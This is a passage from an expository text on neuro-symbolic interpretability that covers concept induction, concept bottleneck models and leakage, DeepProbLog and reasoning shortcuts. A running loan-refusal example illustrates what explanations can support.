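Dalal and colleagues consider concept induction the best of the three methods. It produced the most distinct labels, and people can follow the logic of its search, whereas CLIP and GPT-4 are themselves opaque. Seeing how a program chose a label is useful but doesn't make the label correct, and GPT-4 found confirmed labels for more units than concept induction did.

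A better argument against GPT-4's labels is that most of them name whole scenes, such as "Bathroom" and "Kitchen", which are nearly the same as the network's possible outputs. It hardly explains anything to say that a picture shows a bathroom because the bathroom unit is active. Concept induction labelled one of the same units "shower stall, cistern", which at least names something a person could point to as evidence.

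Concept induction doesn't always avoid this problem. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with a different network, InceptionV3, and photographs from the SUN2012 collection. They confirmed labels for 32 of the 64 units, and 29 passed the statistical test. But six of the 32 had the same label, "snowy mountain", which was one of the ten scenes the network was trained to recognise. Another unit was labelled "broccoli, cheese", which seems unlikely to be what it detects, since the network sorts rooms and landscapes. The unit may respond to kitchens or to food in general.

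The names also have to make sense to people. Barua, Widmer and Hitzler (2024), in *Concept Induction using LLMs*, showed raters pairs of image sets and asked which of two lists of seven concepts better described what one set had and the other lacked. The 265 raters whose answers counted preferred human-written lists to ECII's 83% of the time, GPT-4's lists to ECII's 63% of the time, and human-written lists to GPT-4's 69% of the time.

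These raters judged differences between pictures, not labels for hidden units, so their preferences aren't evidence about what a network computes. The preferences do suggest that ECII's words are less natural than GPT-4's, which matters for the first of the four tests, whether the recipient understands the premises. But a familiar word isn't necessarily more faithful. The raters could have preferred "kitchen" to "dish rack" even if a unit responded only to dish racks.

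### Comparing regions instead of lists

Concept induction knows which objects are in a photograph but not where they are. Network Dissection, an earlier method by Bau and colleagues which Lee and colleagues describe in their survey, uses their position. People first outline every instance of a concept in a set of pictures, for example every head. The method then takes a unit that produces a map of its activity over the picture, marks the area $M(x)$ where the activity exceeds a threshold, and compares it with the outlined area $L_C(x)$ for concept $C$:

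$$\text{IoU}(C) = \frac{\sum_x |M(x) \cap L_C(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x) \cup L_C(x)|}$$

IoU stands for "intersection over union". If a unit is active over 100 pixels of a picture, a crosswalk covers 80, and the two areas share 60, their union is 120 pixels and the score for that picture is 60/120, or 0.5. The method gives the unit the concept's name if the score over the whole set of pictures is high enough. Mu and colleagues later allowed logical combinations, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", and found that these fitted units better than single concepts.

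Concept induction doesn't establish which part of a picture activates unit 1. Several pictures that activated the unit without showing a crosswalk contained other parts of roads. Dalal and colleagues suspected that these parts were responsible, but a list of objects can't show whether they were right. Network Dissection could help by mapping whether the unit's activation covers the stripes, the tarmac or the bushes beside the road.

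Network Dissection takes a lot of manual work, since someone has to outline each concept in many pictures, and it can only find concepts that people have outlined. It also only works on units that produce a map of activity. The 64 units in ResNet50V2's last hidden layer each produce a single number for the whole picture, so the method couldn't label them directly.

### Several concepts to a unit, several units to a concept

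A single label can mislead, because a unit may respond to more than the labelled concept, and other units may respond to that concept too. For example, ECII's third choice for unit 1 was "bushes, bush", with a coverage of 0.993 against 0.994 for "cross walk", and 48% of new pictures of bushes activated the unit.

*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) measures how often units respond to things outside their label. Unit 1 was active for 28% of pictures without a crosswalk. Counting only activations above 40% of the maximum reduces this to 1.5%. But in the earlier experiment, the median activation for pictures of crosswalks was 4.13, which is below 40% of the maximum of 10.90. The stricter threshold would therefore miss more than half of the crosswalks.

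They wanted to let a user read off what the network had detected, along with a margin of error. For a unit labelled "buffet", 12.4% of pictures without a buffet activated the unit above 20% of its maximum. They concluded that when the unit is this active, "buffet" is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. That does not follow, because the share of wrong detections also depends on how rare buffets are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 photographs show a buffet and the unit responds to all 10. It would also respond to about 123 of the other 990, so more than nine in ten detections would be wrong. The 12.4% was measured on pictures from Google Images, and on ADE20K photographs the figure was 25.8%.

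Combining units works better than using one. Four units had labels involving skyscrapers. The best was active for 99% of skyscraper pictures and 55% of other pictures. All four were active together for 81% of the skyscraper pictures and 13% of the others. Dalal and colleagues found this group because its labels were related in meaning. Checking every group would be impossible, since even 64 units form about $2^{64}$ groups.

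The 2024 comparison of labelling methods gives further evidence that concepts are spread over many units. One unit was labelled "paper towels, jar" but did not activate for any of 87 new pictures of them. A classifier that used all 64 units recognised paper towels 92% of the time. It may have relied partly on recognising kitchens, and like any probe, it doesn't show that the network uses the information. Still, the failure of one unit's label evidently doesn't mean that the layer lacks the concept.

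### When the ontology has no word for it

The search can only return what the ontology contains. In another test, Sarker and colleagues used DL-Learner to find what distinguished warehouses from workrooms, and it returned that warehouses contain "neither furniture nor industrial supply". Furniture alone did not separate the two sets, partly because SUMO does not classify a shelf as furniture. With a different ontology, the same photographs could have produced a different explanation.

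A missing class is harder to notice. Suppose the bank's unit 212 actually responds to two postcodes. All 20 applicants who activate it strongly live there, and none of the other 20 do. An expression about postcodes would have a coverage of 1. But if the bank's ontology has classes only for financial events, the program will return "has missed a repayment", with a coverage of 0.825. If most people who miss repayments live in those postcodes, the label will probably pass tests on new applicants too.

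One remedy is a larger vocabulary. In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) studied networks that can classify photographs of plants from a small patch that is mostly background. Because an ontology of objects would be of little use for such patches, they described each patch with 338 measurements of properties such as edges and texture, divided each measurement into ranges, and made every range a class.

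They tested 48,013 pairs of a unit and a family of measurements. In 27.4% of them, the patches that fitted the label activated the unit more strongly than the others, by a statistically significant margin of at least medium size. The average rate was 40% in the middle layers and 12% in the deep ones. The comparison between depths is uneven, because they used a language model to select which families to test at each layer, and they tested edges only in the middle layers. But the rate also fell, from 55% to 34%, for one family of texture measurements that they tested at all three depths.

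For one family of shape measurements, all 7,759 searches that returned a result returned "Thing", a class that contains everything and so explains nothing about the unit. The successful labels consist of classes such as a texture measurement between 0.105 and 0.150. These may describe the unit more accurately than an object's name would, but they would be about as useful to a farmer as "hidden unit 212 was active".

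### Changing the input, then the unit

All these labels are based on correlations. Lee and colleagues distinguish two experiments that test for causal effects. A researcher can change a concept in the input and observe the unit, or change the unit and observe the output.

The bank needs to check both the unit's name and its effect on the decision. To check the name "has missed a repayment", an engineer could remove the missed repayments from Ana's file, leave her postcode unchanged, and see whether unit 212 becomes less active. If it doesn't, the name is wrong for her case. To check whether the unit affected the decision, the engineer could set it to zero and recalculate her score. If only the second experiment shows an effect, unit 212 helped cause the refusal, but the bank doesn't know what the unit stands for.

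Bau and colleagues have done the second kind of experiment with networks that generate pictures. They found units that corresponded to trees, and when they removed these units, the network generated scenes with fewer trees. The main concept induction experiments don't include this step. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi acknowledge that their associations don't establish which features influence a classification, and leave such interventions to future work.

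Their results show why counting labels is no substitute for measuring how much a network relies on the background. On weed and crop photographs, the networks correctly identified 91% of the background patches, compared with 50% by guessing. On sugarcane photographs, they identified 17%, compared with 9% by guessing. The weed networks relied on the background far more, yet 29% of their tested pairs passed, compared with 41% in the sugarcane networks.

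### Names without a rule

Even if every unit were named correctly, the bank would have only premises, and no rule leading from them to the decision to refuse Ana. Confalonieri and Guizzardi, in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explanations for Neuro-symbolic AI*, report a common criticism that post hoc approximations of a network give no logical reasons for its decisions. They hope ontologies can help supply such reasons.

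An ontology supports some inferences. In an example by Confalonieri and Guizzardi, every professor is a researcher with a tenured position, every researcher has a PhD, and Mike is a professor, so Mike has a PhD. Ribeiro and Leite, whose work Lee and colleagues describe, used this kind of inference with a neural network. They trained classifiers to detect "long train" and "freight train" in the network's activations, then used a rule in a knowledge base to infer "long freight train".

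These steps work because they depend on what the words mean or on how a domain classifies things. In Toulmin's terms, they have the same kind of backing as the step from whale to mammal. The bank could use an ontology to infer that a missed mortgage payment is a missed repayment. But it couldn't infer from any classification of payments that someone who has missed three repayments is too risky to lend to, because that is a claim about how borrowers behave.

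Each unit in the network's last hidden layer has a weight for each possible output. If every unit had a name, an engineer could list what each one added to the score, as one can for Ana's original single unit. But 30 of the 50 active units in ResNet50V2 had no confirmed label, so most of the contributions listed would come from unnamed units. To guarantee that every unit had a name, the bank would have to impose the concepts during training.

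## Predicting through a layer of named concepts

Engineers can make sure that every unit in a layer has a name by choosing the names first and training the units to match them. Models that made predictions from human-specified attributes date back to at least 2009. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the approach its present name and showed how to apply it to almost any neural network. A network $g$ reads the raw input $x$ and estimates a value for each concept. A second, usually much smaller model $f$ makes the prediction from those values and receives nothing else:

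$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

Suppose the bank rebuilds its network this way. $g$ reads a year of Ana's account statements and estimates two concepts, "has a steady income" ($c_1$) and "repays on time" ($c_2$). The score is $2c_1 + 3c_2 - 2.5$, which the logistic curve converts to a probability that she will repay. $g$ estimates $c_1$ at 0.9 and $c_2$ at 0.2, so the score is 1.8 + 0.6 − 2.5 = −0.1 and the probability is about 0.48. The bank requires a probability above 0.5, so it refuses her.

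An employee then sees from the statements that Ana's three repayments failed because of a bank error. The employee changes $c_2$ to 1, which raises the score to 2.3 and the probability to about 0.91, so Ana gets the loan. Koh and colleagues call such a correction an *intervention*. It requires no retraining, and the employee doesn't need to understand anything inside $g$.

### Three ways to train it

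The training examples need concept values $c$ from experts as well as inputs $x$ and correct answers $y$. One loss, $L_C$, measures errors in the concepts, and another, $L_Y$, measures errors in the prediction. *Independent* training fits the two parts separately, so $f$ learns from the experts' values:

$$\min_g \sum_i L_C\big(g(x_i), c_i\big), \qquad \min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c_i), y_i\big)$$

*Sequential* training fits $g$ in the same way, then fits $f$ to the estimates that $g$ produces:

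$$\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big)$$

*Joint* training fits both at once:

$$\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda L_C\big(g(x_i), c_i\big)\Big]$$

With a small $\lambda$, joint training lets $g$ depart from the experts' concepts whenever that improves the prediction.

### Knee X-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues tested all three on two tasks. The first was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The knee errors below are root mean square errors on that scale. The second task was to identify 200 bird species from 11,788 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

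| Model | Error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Predicting through concepts did not reduce accuracy on the knee task but did on the bird task, especially without joint training. The bottleneck models also identified the concepts more accurately than linear probes fitted to the standard network after training. On the bird task, the probes got 9.3% of the attributes wrong on average, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models.

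To simulate interventions, Koh and colleagues replaced estimated concepts with the values in the data. Correcting two concepts reduced the knee error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist took part, so this shows what perfect corrections could achieve. The bird results are even more optimistic, because Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes by majority vote. If most crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, all crows were given that label.

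In another test, they pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species appeared in one kind of place during training and a different kind afterwards. The standard network misidentified 62.7% of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. The bottleneck relied less on backgrounds because the many species that share an attribute like black wings had different backgrounds.

One result from Koh and colleagues gave good reason not to take the concept names at face value. When they trained a knee model jointly with $\lambda$ = 0.01, replacing its concept estimates with the true values made its predictions slightly worse.

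### What a decimal can carry

A likely cause is that $g$ usually passes on a probability, not a yes or no. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez) illustrates the problem with a classifier whose only concepts are "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so these concepts can't distinguish them. But joint training could teach $g$ to output 0.64 for fur and 0.61 for tail when given a cat, and the reverse when given a dog. A user would read both outputs as "probably fur, probably a tail". Yet if $f$ computes 100 × (fur − tail), a cat scores 3 and a dog −3, which the logistic curve turns into probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 that the animal is a cat.

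Researchers call it *leakage* when a concept's value carries information about the answer that has nothing to do with the concept. For example, the second decimal of "repays on time" could encode Ana's postcode, which $f$ could then use. If an employee set the value to 1, that would correct the concept but also erase the postcode, and a model that relied on the postcode could become less accurate.

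In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues looked for leakage by training knee models with only one concept each. A model given only the true value of that concept had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, so their single "concept" must have contained much more information than its name suggested. Independent and sequential models had about the same error as the model given the true concept.

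Separate training doesn't always prevent leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, sequentially trained a model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using the concepts "is a four" and "is a five". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so the true answer to both was always no and the model should have been right half the time. It was right 69% of the time. The estimated probability that a digit is a four depends on how closely it resembles one, so it contains some information about which other digit it is.

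Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues made up a task that depended on three independent facts and gave a joint model concepts for only two. A network given the true values of those two had an AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.875. The joint model reached 0.999, evidently by passing the third fact through the other two concepts.

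Havasi and colleagues' tests on the birds produced the most extreme figures. One joint model, with $\lambda$ = 0.01, identified 82.1% of the species but got the full list of concepts right for only 0.1% of the photographs. This measure is harsh because one mistake among 112 attributes counts as failure. Koh and colleagues' joint model, with the same $\lambda$, had an average error of 3.1% per attribute, or three to four mistakes per bird. But in Havasi and colleagues' tests, joint and sequential models still misidentified birds when given every correct attribute, which is hard to explain unless the models depended on the leaked information.

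### Measuring the leak

The bank wouldn't notice leakage by checking its model's accuracy, because leakage tends to improve it. Most measures instead use mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which is the amount by which knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task as occurring when the estimated concept contains more information about the answer than the true one does:

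$$I(\hat{C}_j; Y) > I(C_j; Y)$$

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures how much information the decimals add once the yes-or-no values are known. In the example of fur and tails, cats and dogs both round to "yes, yes", so only the decimals identify the species. If cats and dogs are equally common, the leakage is one bit.

A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, each trained once. The standard bottleneck had a task leakage of 0.052. A concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers and so has more room for extra information, had 0.098. An energy-based model had 0.002, but only because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concepts would therefore be useless for explaining the prediction.

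### Closing it

The obvious remedy is to round every concept to yes or no, making it *hard*, before passing it to $f$. In Havasi and colleagues' tests, a model with hard concepts identified 79.5% of the birds, against 82.7% for the best model with probabilities. The hard model got all 112 attributes right 68% of the time.

They blamed part of the lost accuracy on $g$ estimating every concept separately, so that it can report impossible combinations such as fur and scales. In their improved version, $g$ takes the concepts it has already predicted into account when it predicts the next one:

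$$p(c_k \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1})$$

This model got all the attributes right 81.4% of the time and identified 81.7% of the species. On this task, preventing the probabilities from leaking lowered accuracy by only one percentage point, but the model took longer to train.

Missing concepts need another solution. Havasi and colleagues added a *side channel* of unnamed yes-or-no concepts, which a user can leave out of the prediction when every reason has to have a name. They also defined a completeness score for the named concepts:

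$$C = \frac{I(y;c)}{I(y;c,x)}$$

A score of 0.6 would mean that the bank's named concepts contained 60% of the available information about whether applicants repay. Koh and colleagues had worried that a side channel would prevent clean interventions on a single concept, but corrections remained effective in Havasi and colleagues' experiments.

Rounding has drawbacks of its own. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even meaningless yes-or-no concepts, chosen at random, can together reveal a surprising amount about the input, because their pattern of yeses and noes can also serve as a code. Rounding also discards the model's uncertainty. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) proposes running $g$ repeatedly with some of its units switched off at random, rounding the concepts each time and averaging the results. On artificial data whose concepts were useless for the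 task, rounding brought accuracy down to about 50%, as it should. On tasks where uncertainty mattered, averaging restored some of the benefit of including it.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective. It rewards a unit for containing its concept but not for containing *only* its concept. In the worst case, a unit could encode the entire input and still satisfy it. They therefore add a penalty for everything else the unit contains. For yes-or-no concepts, it amounts to

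$$\gamma \sum_j (z_j - t_j)^2$$

where $z_j$ is the unit's value before conversion to a probability, and the target $t_j$ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Small variations of the kind that separated cats from dogs now increase the loss. As with any penalty, though, this discourages leakage without ruling it out.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that leakage isn't always bad, because forcing a model to rely on the bottleneck alone can make it much less accurate. This is a reasonable argument for a model that screens X-rays a doctor will look at anyway, but a poor defence of the bank's model, because Ana can't dispute information that the concept names don't describe.

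### Concepts that nobody labelled

Experts' labels are expensive, and many tasks have none. *Label-free* bottlenecks replace them with other models. Lee and colleagues describe versions that take their list of concepts from ConceptNet (a knowledge graph of everyday facts), from the 20,000 most common English words, or from the language model GPT-3. CLIP then converts each concept into a vector $v_j$ and the picture into a vector $e(x)$, and the concept's value is the similarity between the two:

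$$\hat{c}_j = \frac{v_j \cdot e(x)}{\lVert v_j \rVert\,\lVert e(x) \rVert}$$

According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), most concept bottlenecks now build on CLIP. This makes them easy to build, but a high similarity between a photograph and "striped chest" doesn't mean the photograph shows one. CLIP might give a high score to a bird facing away from the camera because birds of its kind often have striped chests.

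In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026), Marra, Genevès and colleagues warn that label-free models may inherit such mismatches from the models that supply their concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compared these concepts with experts' annotations and found that the two could differ considerably, depending on the task. Concepts that scored well for accuracy did not reliably do well in other respects, such as freedom from leakage.

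Label-free models also tend to use too many concepts. *AnyBottle* (2026) notes that vocabularies of thousands are common even for specialised tasks that need far fewer. Its method selects a small set of features that reproduces an opaque network's decisions, and uses fewer of them for easy inputs. A program then names the features and tests the names by changing the features. This gives users a list they can read, but the names are assigned after training, as in concept induction, and could be wrong.

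### Concept layers in language models

Language models can have concept layers too. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, by Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, describes a design called CB-LLM. When the task is to classify texts, a language model proposes concepts for each category, and a second model scores how well each training text matches each concept. The main network learns to reproduce these scores, and a linear layer predicts the category from them. With film reviews, for example, a user can see that "praises the acting" counted towards "positive".

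Writing text is harder, because no manageable list of concepts contains everything needed to choose the next word. CB-LLM therefore adds a second layer of unnamed units beside the named ones. Its training penalises the unnamed layer for containing information about the named concepts, because the model could otherwise make its predictions without the named units. Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs, similarly combines concepts named in advance with others learned during training, plus a remainder that belongs to no concept.

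The share of a prediction that passes through the *named* concepts is the important figure for an explanation. The share that passes through the whole concept layer can be much larger because it includes discovered concepts, whose meanings people have to work out afterwards. If the bank used such a model to write Ana's letter, named concepts might influence its subject and tone while the unnamed units determined most of the words.

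### Comparing evidence with an expert's graph

X-NeSyL, a method by Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2021), supplements a list of named concepts with a knowledge graph of experts' views on which concepts should count for which answer. In their example, a network first detects elements of a building's façade, such as arches and windows, and a classifier then predicts the architectural style from those elements. The experts' graph links each element to the styles it belongs to, so a horseshoe arch is linked to the Hispano-Muslim style and a pointed arch to Gothic.

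The method then uses SHAP values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, to calculate how much each detected element contributed. If a horseshoe arch counted towards Gothic, the network's evidence conflicts with the graph. The size of such conflicts measures how far the model departs from expert knowledge, and training can use this measure to correct the model.

This partly supplies what Toulmin called backing, because a link in the graph gives a reason for the classifier's step that doesn't come from the same training photographs. It works well for architectural styles, which experts define partly by such elements. A similar graph drawn by the bank's lending staff would still need default records to support it. Agreement with the graph also doesn't guarantee that the network detected the right feature, since it might recognise "horseshoe arch" from the colour of the stone.

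### When people can correct the concepts

Most experiments on interventions replace the person with correct values from a dataset. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested 705 people. One group of 363 judged whether emails were fraudulent, and the other 342 sorted photographs of sparrows into two species. Each person saw ten items and received one of four levels of help. The bottleneck had six concepts, and the researchers chose the items so that it predicted eight of the ten correctly.

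| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Prediction only | 81% | 79% |
| Prediction and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Prediction and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

The differences among the three groups with help weren't statistically significant for either task. The people with the most help were only three percentage points more accurate than the model alone.

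Some of the benefit doesn't show in the averages. When the model was wrong about an email, people who saw its concepts but couldn't change them were right 68% of the time, against 55% for those who saw only the prediction. The concepts evidently helped some people notice the model's mistake. With the sparrows, people were right on 88% of the photographs where they changed a concept and 79% of the others. With the emails, changing a concept made no significant difference. Bogani and colleagues suggest that this is because concepts like "time pressure" are more subjective than visible features like a striped chest.

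About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. When they were excluded, the group's accuracy on sparrows was 86%, significantly higher than that of people who saw only the prediction. Those who made changes may have been more motivated, though excluding the others made no difference for emails. People were much more likely to change a sparrow concept when the model had it wrong (33%) than when it had it right (5%), but they still left two-thirds of its mistakes unchanged. On one of eight questions about trust, those who made changes rated the model lower than people who saw only its prediction, which may be a good thing because the model is wrong one time in five.

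### What Ana could dispute

These people were helping to make a decision, while Ana would be contesting one. A bottleneck would provide her with premises in plain words, as the first of the four tests requires, as long as the list of concepts is short and the names mean what she thinks they mean.

For the second test, the weights 2 and 3 show how each premise counts but, as in the original single unit, have no backing. Some bottlenecks don't show even this much. Koh and colleagues' knee model used a small neural network for $f$. When they replaced it with a linear formula, which is easier to read, corrections became less effective, and they couldn't explain why.

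The third test, faithfulness, can give different results for different parts of the model. Marra and colleagues point out that such an explanation can be faithful to the reasoning over the symbols without explaining how the network produced them. If nothing leaks, "repays on time: 0.2" did lower Ana's score, but $g$ might have computed the 0.2 from her postcode. Margeloiu and colleagues found a hint of this problem in the bird models, whose "wing pattern" concept seemed to depend on the whole bird, although they doubted that their method for locating the evidence was reliable. Rounding the concepts wouldn't help, because the problem is in how $g$ computes them. The bank's inspector would have to test $g$ by changing its input, as with unit 212.

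Concept bottlenecks do best on the fourth test. If Ana shows that the bank caused the failed payments, an employee can correct $c_2$ and anyone can calculate the new score. But the correction changes only the concept's value in the model. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may help a model predict arthritis without causing it, so reducing the swelling wouldn't cure the patient. Similarly, Ana can't learn from the formula whether a year of punctual repayments would make her better able to afford the loan. Like the single unit, the formula also can't account for facts outside its inputs, such as savings that would cover her whole debt.

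## Reasoning with logical rules over predicted symbols

The bank's concept bottleneck multiplied its two concepts by 2 and 3, and nothing in the model justified those numbers. Engineers can replace that last step with explicit logical rules. A network still predicts symbols such as "has missed three repayments", but a rule from the bank's lending policy then derives the decision from them. The rule is a warrant in Toulmin's sense, which the bank's staff wrote and can defend. Unlike rules extracted from a network afterwards, this rule also computes the decision.

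Most of these systems train without labels for the symbols. People supply the rules and the final answers, and the network learns to predict symbols from which the rules produce those answers. This saves a lot of expensive labelling, but the network can learn the wrong meaning for a symbol.

### Adding two handwritten digits

ProbLog is a logic programming language in which facts have probabilities. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues extended it to create DeepProbLog, in which neural networks can supply some of those probabilities (*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, 2019). In their standard example, the program adds two handwritten digits. A training pair might show a 3 and a 5 and have the label 8, but neither image is labelled individually.

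The program has two lines. The first uses the network to give each image a probability for every digit from 0 to 9. The second line is the rule that two images add up to Z if the first image shows N1, the second image shows N2, and Z = N1 + N2.

Suppose the images show a 0 and a 1. For the first image, the network gives "0" a probability of 0.8 and "1" a probability of 0.1. For the second, it gives "0" 0.2 and "1" 0.6. Two digits can add up to 1 in two ways, as 0 + 1 or 1 + 0, so

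$$P(\text{sum} = 1) = 0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.50$$

In general, DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of symbols from which the rules derive the answer.

The correct sum is 1, so this probability should be close to 1. Training uses the loss $L = -\ln P$ and the chain rule to find out how each weight $\theta$ in the network contributed to the error:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial P}\sum_i \frac{\partial P}{\partial p_i}\,\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial \theta}$$

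The first factor is −1/0.50 = −2. The middle factor comes from the rule. For the first image, it is 0.6 for the digit 0, because a 0 there needs a 1 in the second image, and 0.2 for the digit 1. It is zero for the digit 7, because no digit added to 7 makes 1. The last factor is ordinary back-propagation inside the network. The ten probabilities must sum to 1, so the training step makes "0" more likely for the first image and every other digit less likely, and the network learns to recognise digits from errors in the sum.

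With 30,000 training pairs, DeepProbLog got 97.2% of new sums right, and an ordinary network that predicted the sum directly got 93.5%. With only 300 pairs, DeepProbLog averaged 67.2% and the ordinary network 23.6%, though DeepProbLog's results varied widely from run to run. DeepProbLog's network only has to learn ten digits, while the ordinary network has to learn a hundred combinations of digits. When Manhaeve and colleagues put the same digit network into a program for adding two-digit numbers, the program got 93.4% of the sums right without further training.

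In *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025) found that researchers in this field often tailor toy tasks to the method they are proposing, and they consider such tasks unsuitable for comparing methods. Digit addition suits DeepProbLog because one correct rule gives every answer, whereas no lending policy predicts defaults perfectly.

### Rules at run time and rules in training

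DeepProbLog uses its rules every time it runs. The *semantic loss*, a common alternative, uses them only in training. The network outputs both the symbols $c$ and the answer, and training adds a penalty based on the rules $K$ and the correct answer $y$:

$$-\log \sum_{c\,:\,(c,\,y)\text{ satisfies }K} P(c \mid x)$$

The sum is the probability that the network's symbols fit the correct answer. DeepProbLog computes essentially the same sum, and *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) notes that its reasoning layer affects the network exactly as the semantic loss does.

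The difference appears after training. Suppose the bank's policy is to refuse anyone who has missed three repayments, and the network is certain that an applicant has done so. In DeepProbLog, approval then has a probability of zero. With the semantic loss, a separate output produces the decision, which might still be an approval if the applicant is unusual. However, the semantic loss lets the bank delete the rules after training and get decisions faster, because exact reasoning over many uncertain symbols can be extremely slow.

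Another reason to keep the rules, according to Marra and colleagues, is that people can then inspect how the symbols led to a particular prediction. The bank could show Ana the rule that produced her refusal, whereas with the semantic loss it could only show her a rule that the network usually obeys.

*Logic Tensor Networks*, a third design, translate the rules into fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. They use the rules in training and at run time, but can still produce an answer that breaks a rule.

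### Learning the rules

People can't always write down the rules in advance. The Deep Concept Reasoner, which Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, introduced, writes a rule for each input. One small network decides which concepts are relevant, and another decides whether each relevant concept should be present or absent. The system then applies the resulting rule to the concepts' truth values, which lie between 0 and 1:

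$$\hat{y} = \min_i\, \max(1 - r_i,\; \ell_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the relevance of concept $i$, and $\ell_i$ is how well the concept meets the rule's requirement. In their toy example, a banana is yellow and not round, and softness is irrelevant. Suppose a fruit is 0.9 yellow, 0.2 round and 0.7 soft. "Yellow" contributes 0.9 and "not round" contributes 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. "Soft" has a relevance of 0, so it contributes 1 and cannot lower the result. The score for "banana" is the smallest of these values, 0.8.

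Barbiero and colleagues report that the system was up to 25% more accurate than other interpretable concept-based models. It also recovered known rules, even in a test without concept labels. But the networks that generate the rules use longer lists of numbers instead of the truth values. These lists can contain other information about the input, so the leakage that affects concept bottlenecks could influence the choice of rule. The system could also apply one rule to Ana and another to her neighbour, and nobody could read all its possible rules in advance.

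Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, deal with the last problem by having the model learn a fixed rulebook. For each input, a neural network selects one rule from the book, and the model applies that rule to the concepts. Suppose the bank's rulebook has two rules:

1. Approve if the applicant has a steady income.
2. Approve if the applicant has a steady income and no missed repayments.

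Before the bank uses the model, software can prove that the model will never approve anyone it predicts has no steady income, because both rules require a steady income. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) extends this kind of check to rules that connect concepts, such as the rule that "black wings" excludes "white wings".

The proof doesn't cover the choice between the rules. Ana has a steady income and missed repayments, so the first rule grants her the loan and the second refuses it. If the selector applies the second rule only in certain neighbourhoods, the bank can give her a correct derivation of her refusal that leaves out why she was treated differently. Debot and colleagues prove that, with as few as three suitable rules, the selector can produce any answer, whatever the concepts are. They try to prevent this by training the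 model to learn rules that resemble the typical inputs they apply to. This makes the rules easier to understand, but an inspector would still have to test the selector.

### Twenty-seven ways to read a street

Even when people write correct rules, a model can get the right answers from symbols that don't mean what their names suggest. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) call these cases *reasoning shortcuts* and analyse them in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*.

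The main example is a self-driving car with the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian". For each road scene, the network outputs two yes-or-no symbols, "red light" and "pedestrian". Four situations are possible: neither, a red light only, a pedestrian only, or both. The training labels only specify whether the car should stop.

"Neither" is the only situation in which the car should go, so the network has to represent it correctly. In the other three the car should stop, and any of the three combinations of symbols produces that answer. The network can therefore represent each of these three situations in any of three ways. If $M_y$ is the number of situations with the label $y$, the number of readings that fit every label is

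$$\prod_y M_y^{M_y} = 1^1 \times 3^3 = 27$$

One of these readings is intended, and the other 26 are shortcuts. More photographs of the same four situations wouldn't help, because all 27 readings give the right answer in all four.

The shortcuts cause harm only when someone uses the symbols with another rule. Suppose engineers install the network in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. The table shows what happens if the network has swapped the two symbols.

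| On the road | Symbols with the swap | Car | Ambulance should | Ambulance does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Goes | Go | Goes |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stops | Go | Stops |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stops | Stop | **Goes** |
| Both | Both | Stops | Stop | Stops |

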